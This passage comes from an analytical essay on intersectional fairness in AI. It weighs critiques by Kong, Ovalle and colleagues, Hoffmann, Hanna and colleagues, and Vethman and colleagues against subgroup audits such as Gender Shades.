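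Kong is right that choosing groups is a political decision, but the choice isn't necessarily arbitrary just because people can dispute it. An auditor can pick race and sex because of a long record of discrimination, state that reason, and add another group when someone shows that it belongs. Researchers who study oppression instead of attributes face a similar choice, since they can't examine racism, sexism, ableism and every other system in equal depth in one project.

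Kong's harder case is the airport body scanner. The operator must press a button for "male" or "female" before the scan. Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is non-binary, describes setting off an alarm whichever button the operator presses, because the software compares the traveler's body with a standard male or female shape. Kong argues that nobody can demand equal false alarm rates for non-binary people when the system has no category for them.

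This goes too far, because a black-box audit relies on the auditor's labels, not the program's. An auditor could recruit non-binary travelers and count the alarms, much as Scheuerman and colleagues relied on hashtags to label their photographs. Kong herself predicts that Black non-binary travelers would have an even higher false alarm rate, since the scanners also tend to flag hairstyles popular among Black women. Testing that prediction would require comparing combined groups. But the comparison can't add a third option to the operator's screen or make the scanner work without the operator choosing one.

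### Equal chances and strong fairness

Kong argues that even perfect parity may be unfair. Suppose that 30 white men and three Black women apply to a graduate program in philosophy, and an algorithm admits a third of each group, or ten white men and one Black woman. The admission rates are equal, but they preserve a severe imbalance. In a 2018 survey, Black people made up 1.1% of philosophy PhDs, compared with 8.8% of all doctorates. Kong thinks the algorithm may need to admit two or all three of the Black women.

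The example is a good argument that equal admission rates are not enough. It also shows how little an admissions algorithm can do, because admitting all three Black women still leaves them outnumbered by ten to three. Kong traces the shortage to a lack of mentors and to departments that don't take Black feminist philosophy seriously, neither of which an admission rate can change directly. This supports her broader claim, also taken from Young, that looking only at who gets what ignores the institutions that produce the pattern.

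The argument has less force against comparisons of error rates. Mislabelling more white men would not help darker-skinned women, and a gender classifier, if one is needed at all, should aim to make few errors on everyone.

Kong distinguishes weak fairness, which means removing bias from an algorithm after someone has found it, from strong fairness, which means using algorithms to challenge oppression. For COMPAS, the risk-scoring software, a weak approach might be to equalize the rates at which it wrongly marks Black and white defendants as high-risk. A strong approach would be to question what the score is for, and perhaps to redesign the tool to help people escape the poverty, violence or drug use that could lead them to reoffend.

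She expects computer scientists to reply that this is beyond their field. She agrees that ending oppression isn't their responsibility alone, and wants them to work with defendants, prisoners, social workers and judges.

The distinction is useful because designers must then defend a system's purpose as well as its error rates. But Kong offers guiding questions and no way to tell whether a project has succeeded. If a court used a new version of COMPAS to offer drug treatment, someone would have to check who received the treatment and whom it helped, which would soon lead back to comparing groups.

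### Thirty papers and six tenets

Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, examined how AI researchers use intersectionality. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", found 75 relevant papers and kept the 30 published in AI venues. They then checked each paper against six tenets of intersectionality from a book by Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge, using three or four questions per tenet. A paper counted as engaging with a tenet if it answered at least one of that tenet's questions, even implicitly.

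| Tenet | Example of what the reviewers looked for | Papers engaging with it |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Considers combined groups | 97% |
| Social inequality | Explains inequality through its history or social setting | 83% |
| Social justice | Aims to end an injustice as well as document it | 83% |
| Relationality | Discusses how groups or social structures are connected | 60% |
| Social context | States the authors' own position in society | 57% |
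| Social power | Mentions power, or how it might shift | 53% |

The threshold is low. Almost any paper on intersectional fairness considers combined groups, and a paper can meet the threshold for power just by using the word. Ovalle and colleagues mention one that refers to power in its abstract and never discusses it again. When they required answers to at least three questions, the share of papers engaging with relationality fell from 60% to 7%. The 30 papers also include Kong's and several other critiques, which raise the averages. Among ordinary technical papers, the share that seriously discuss power must be below 53%.

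Some of the finer comparisons are weak. Of the 22 papers that cited scholarship on intersectionality, 14 (64%) engaged with power, compared with two (25%) of the eight that did not cite it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about 7% of the time. The finding that no engineering papers engaged with power seems to rest on a single paper, the only one the reviewers tagged solely as engineering. Three people coded 11 of the papers, with 83% agreement on average, but some of the other 19 may have had only one coder. The reviewers also used a single search phrase to find papers, which is a narrow way to sample a field.

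Ovalle and colleagues' close readings are more convincing than their percentages. One group of researchers presented intersectionality as social scientists' term for concerns about subgroups that may face discrimination. Another created an "intersectional" variable by combining each person's ethnicity and marital status. Ovalle and colleagues also object that many researchers discuss power as if the AI system held it, leaving out the people who decide what the system is for.

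They criticize the Bayesian models of Foulds and colleagues on related grounds. They want researchers to state the social assumptions behind borrowing data from larger groups to estimate results for small ones, but they don't reject the practice.

### Looking for a culprit

*Where fairness fails* (Hoffmann, 2019) argues that work on fair algorithms has inherited a weakness of American discrimination law. The legal scholar Alan David Freeman complained in 1978 that courts treated discrimination as the misconduct of identifiable wrongdoers. Victims had to connect a particular harm to a particular culprit, and courts did not consider the wider conditions that made the harm likely. In Hoffmann's view, engineers blame bad data or a bad algorithm in the same way. They say that bias "sneaks in", as if it came from outside, and look for the faulty part to repair.

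The aftermath of Gender Shades fits this description well. The auditors named three faulty products and the makers repaired them, but the repairs did not affect how customers used the classifiers.

Hoffmann also points out that equal error rates can have unequal consequences, since a wealthier person has more time and money to contest a wrong decision. And focusing on disadvantage can leave the standards that favor everyone else unexamined.

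Hoffmann criticizes the method of Kearns and colleagues, arguing that intersectionality is about how institutions create and rank social categories, not a search through random combinations of variables. This is a little unfair, because their method looks for the group a program treats worst, and finding an unexpected one may prompt somebody to ask about its history. She thinks better of Gender Shades, which begins to treat social categories as the product of circumstances. But she objects that making face datasets more representative doesn't address how institutions use the technology, and adds that Buolamwini and Gebru had both raised that issue elsewhere.

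### Race as an attribute

Every table of combined groups also assumes that each person has a race that someone can look up. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, object to treating race as a fixed attribute of a person instead of a relationship that institutions create and maintain. The best-known dataset in the field, from ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, uses racial labels from a sheriff's office in Florida, and one of ProPublica's journalists told the researchers he didn't know how the office had assigned them. A person's recorded race can also change between records in the same jurisdiction.

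Hanna and colleagues adopt a sociologist's distinction between several dimensions of race, including the race a person identifies with, the box they tick on a form, the race other people see, the race they think others see, and physical features such as skin color. These can differ for the same person, and each suits different questions. Police stops depend largely on the race an officer sees, so a study of stops that uses ticked boxes may miss part of the disparity. Researchers studying voting would do better to ask people how they identify.

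Hanna and colleagues name Gender Shades as one of two exceptions to the field's unquestioning use of racial categories. But they also warn, in discussing a proposal for computer-generated "race-like" categories, that people will read such measures as race anyway. Kong does this with skin type, reporting the audit's results for darker-skinned women as error rates for "Black women". Kong also calls the gender classifiers face recognition.

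Hanna and colleagues accept that measuring race is important for finding out whether a system works worse for some people. They oppose replacing it with the computer-generated categories, because race still shapes people's lives even though societies invented it.

### Whether better accuracy helps the people in the pictures

Buolamwini and Gebru anticipated some of this criticism. They wrote that accountability goes beyond technical reports and should include consent and redress, though they did not examine either. They also warned that false positives and unwarranted searches threaten civil liberties, and called for monitoring how police use face recognition as well as its accuracy. An investigation they cite found that police face recognition networks included at least 117 million Americans, and that police were more likely to stop African Americans and run face searches on them.

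Unequal use of this kind can expose one group to more errors even when a program is equally accurate for both, and an auditor who compares only error rates will report no gap. Suppose a program returns the wrong person in one of every 1,000 searches for each of two equally large groups, and police run 30,000 searches for people in the first group and 10,000 for people in the second. The first group's searches will produce 30 false matches and the second group's will produce ten. Since programs mostly confuse people who resemble each other, the first group will also contain about three times as many wrongly suspected people.

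Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025) ask in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame* whether a Black woman whom the police have racially profiled would care about errors being spread more equally across groups if she had little chance to contest them. She probably would, since fewer false matches make a wrongful stop less likely. But she would also want a way to clear her name, which better software would not provide.

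The benefit of accurate gender classification depends on who uses the label. A woman benefits if her photo app stops labeling her a man. If the police use gender to narrow a search, as Buolamwini said they can, a more accurate label may clear her or make her easier to find. Greater accuracy in assigning the labels "male" and "female" does not help people whom neither label describes.

### The case for measuring anyway

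Ovalle and colleagues state that they do not reject subgroup fairness. They recommend a study by Wang and colleagues, which tested how finely to divide racial categories, as an example of statistical work that takes the history of the groups into account. The critics also depend on such comparisons. Kong, for example, supports her argument about philosophy with an estimate that only about 40 Black women had ever earned a doctorate in the subject in the United States.

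A company can deny a disparity that no one has measured, and many companies lack the data to check for one. According to Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences*, most corporate legal and policy teams advise against collecting sensitive demographic data unless the law requires it, partly because they are unsure whether asking for it is acceptable. If a company following that advice doesn't compare subgroups, it may have no evidence about how its product performs for them.

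Gender Shades also shows that a table of error rates can lead people to question more than the algorithm. The Amazon shareholders who cited the audit used error rates to question who should have the technology, which is close to what the critics ask for. Publishing numbers doesn't guarantee that people will ask such questions, though, as New York City's weakly enforced hiring audits show.

Both sides can accept that figures for combined groups are evidence, but they disagree about whether equal figures would be enough. The critics have the better argument on this point, because a system can treat every group equally and still do something it shouldn't do at all.

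### What the critics would do differently

Vethman and colleagues turned the criticism into advice for people who build AI systems. They began with 268 papers from two conferences on AI ethics that mentioned intersectionality, kept the 63 that engaged with more than subgroup comparisons, and sorted 206 recommendations from them into five themes. They discussed drafts with 27 participants at a workshop run by a Dutch research institute. The advice amounts to a different order of work:

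1. Bring in social scientists and people who know the field before defining the problem in technical terms.
2. Write down the team's own position in society and whose views are missing, and return to this when making decisions.
3. Invite the people at risk of harm to help set the project's goals, share control with them and pay them for their time.
4. Work out who benefits from the system, who may suffer from it and who can object.
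5. Only then decide what data and measures can contribute, and combine them with interviews or focus groups.

The last step includes what they call the "zero question", whether AI is suitable for the problem at all. They open with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities unfairly pursued 26,000 families for fraud, and people with dual nationality suffered disproportionately. Equalizing the rate of false accusations would have spread them more evenly among families, while asking the zero question might have prevented them.

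Vethman and colleagues recommend giving people who are harmed a safe way to complain, collectively and anonymously if necessary. They draw on research about borrowers in India, for whom a technical form of accountability didn't work in practice. One project that started from a community's needs built datasets and models with activists who track killings of women. The activists' work determined the software's purpose.

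Vethman and colleagues consider audits like Gender Shades useful as a signal that something is wrong, but warn against using the same measurements to certify a system as free of bias. Buolamwini herself had cautioned against this in her work after Gender Shades.

Vethman and colleagues' advice is more practical than Kong's questions, but it is largely untested. The workshop participants all worked at the same institute and had volunteered, so they were probably more sympathetic than most developers. Some said their employers valued numbers over interviews, or that a project's funding already required an AI solution, which would make the zero question hard to raise. One asked how anybody could check so many intersections, the problem Kong had posed for PA, and the recommendations don't fully answer it. Vethman and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not yet checked their recommendations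 against the priorities of activists or people AI systems have harmed.
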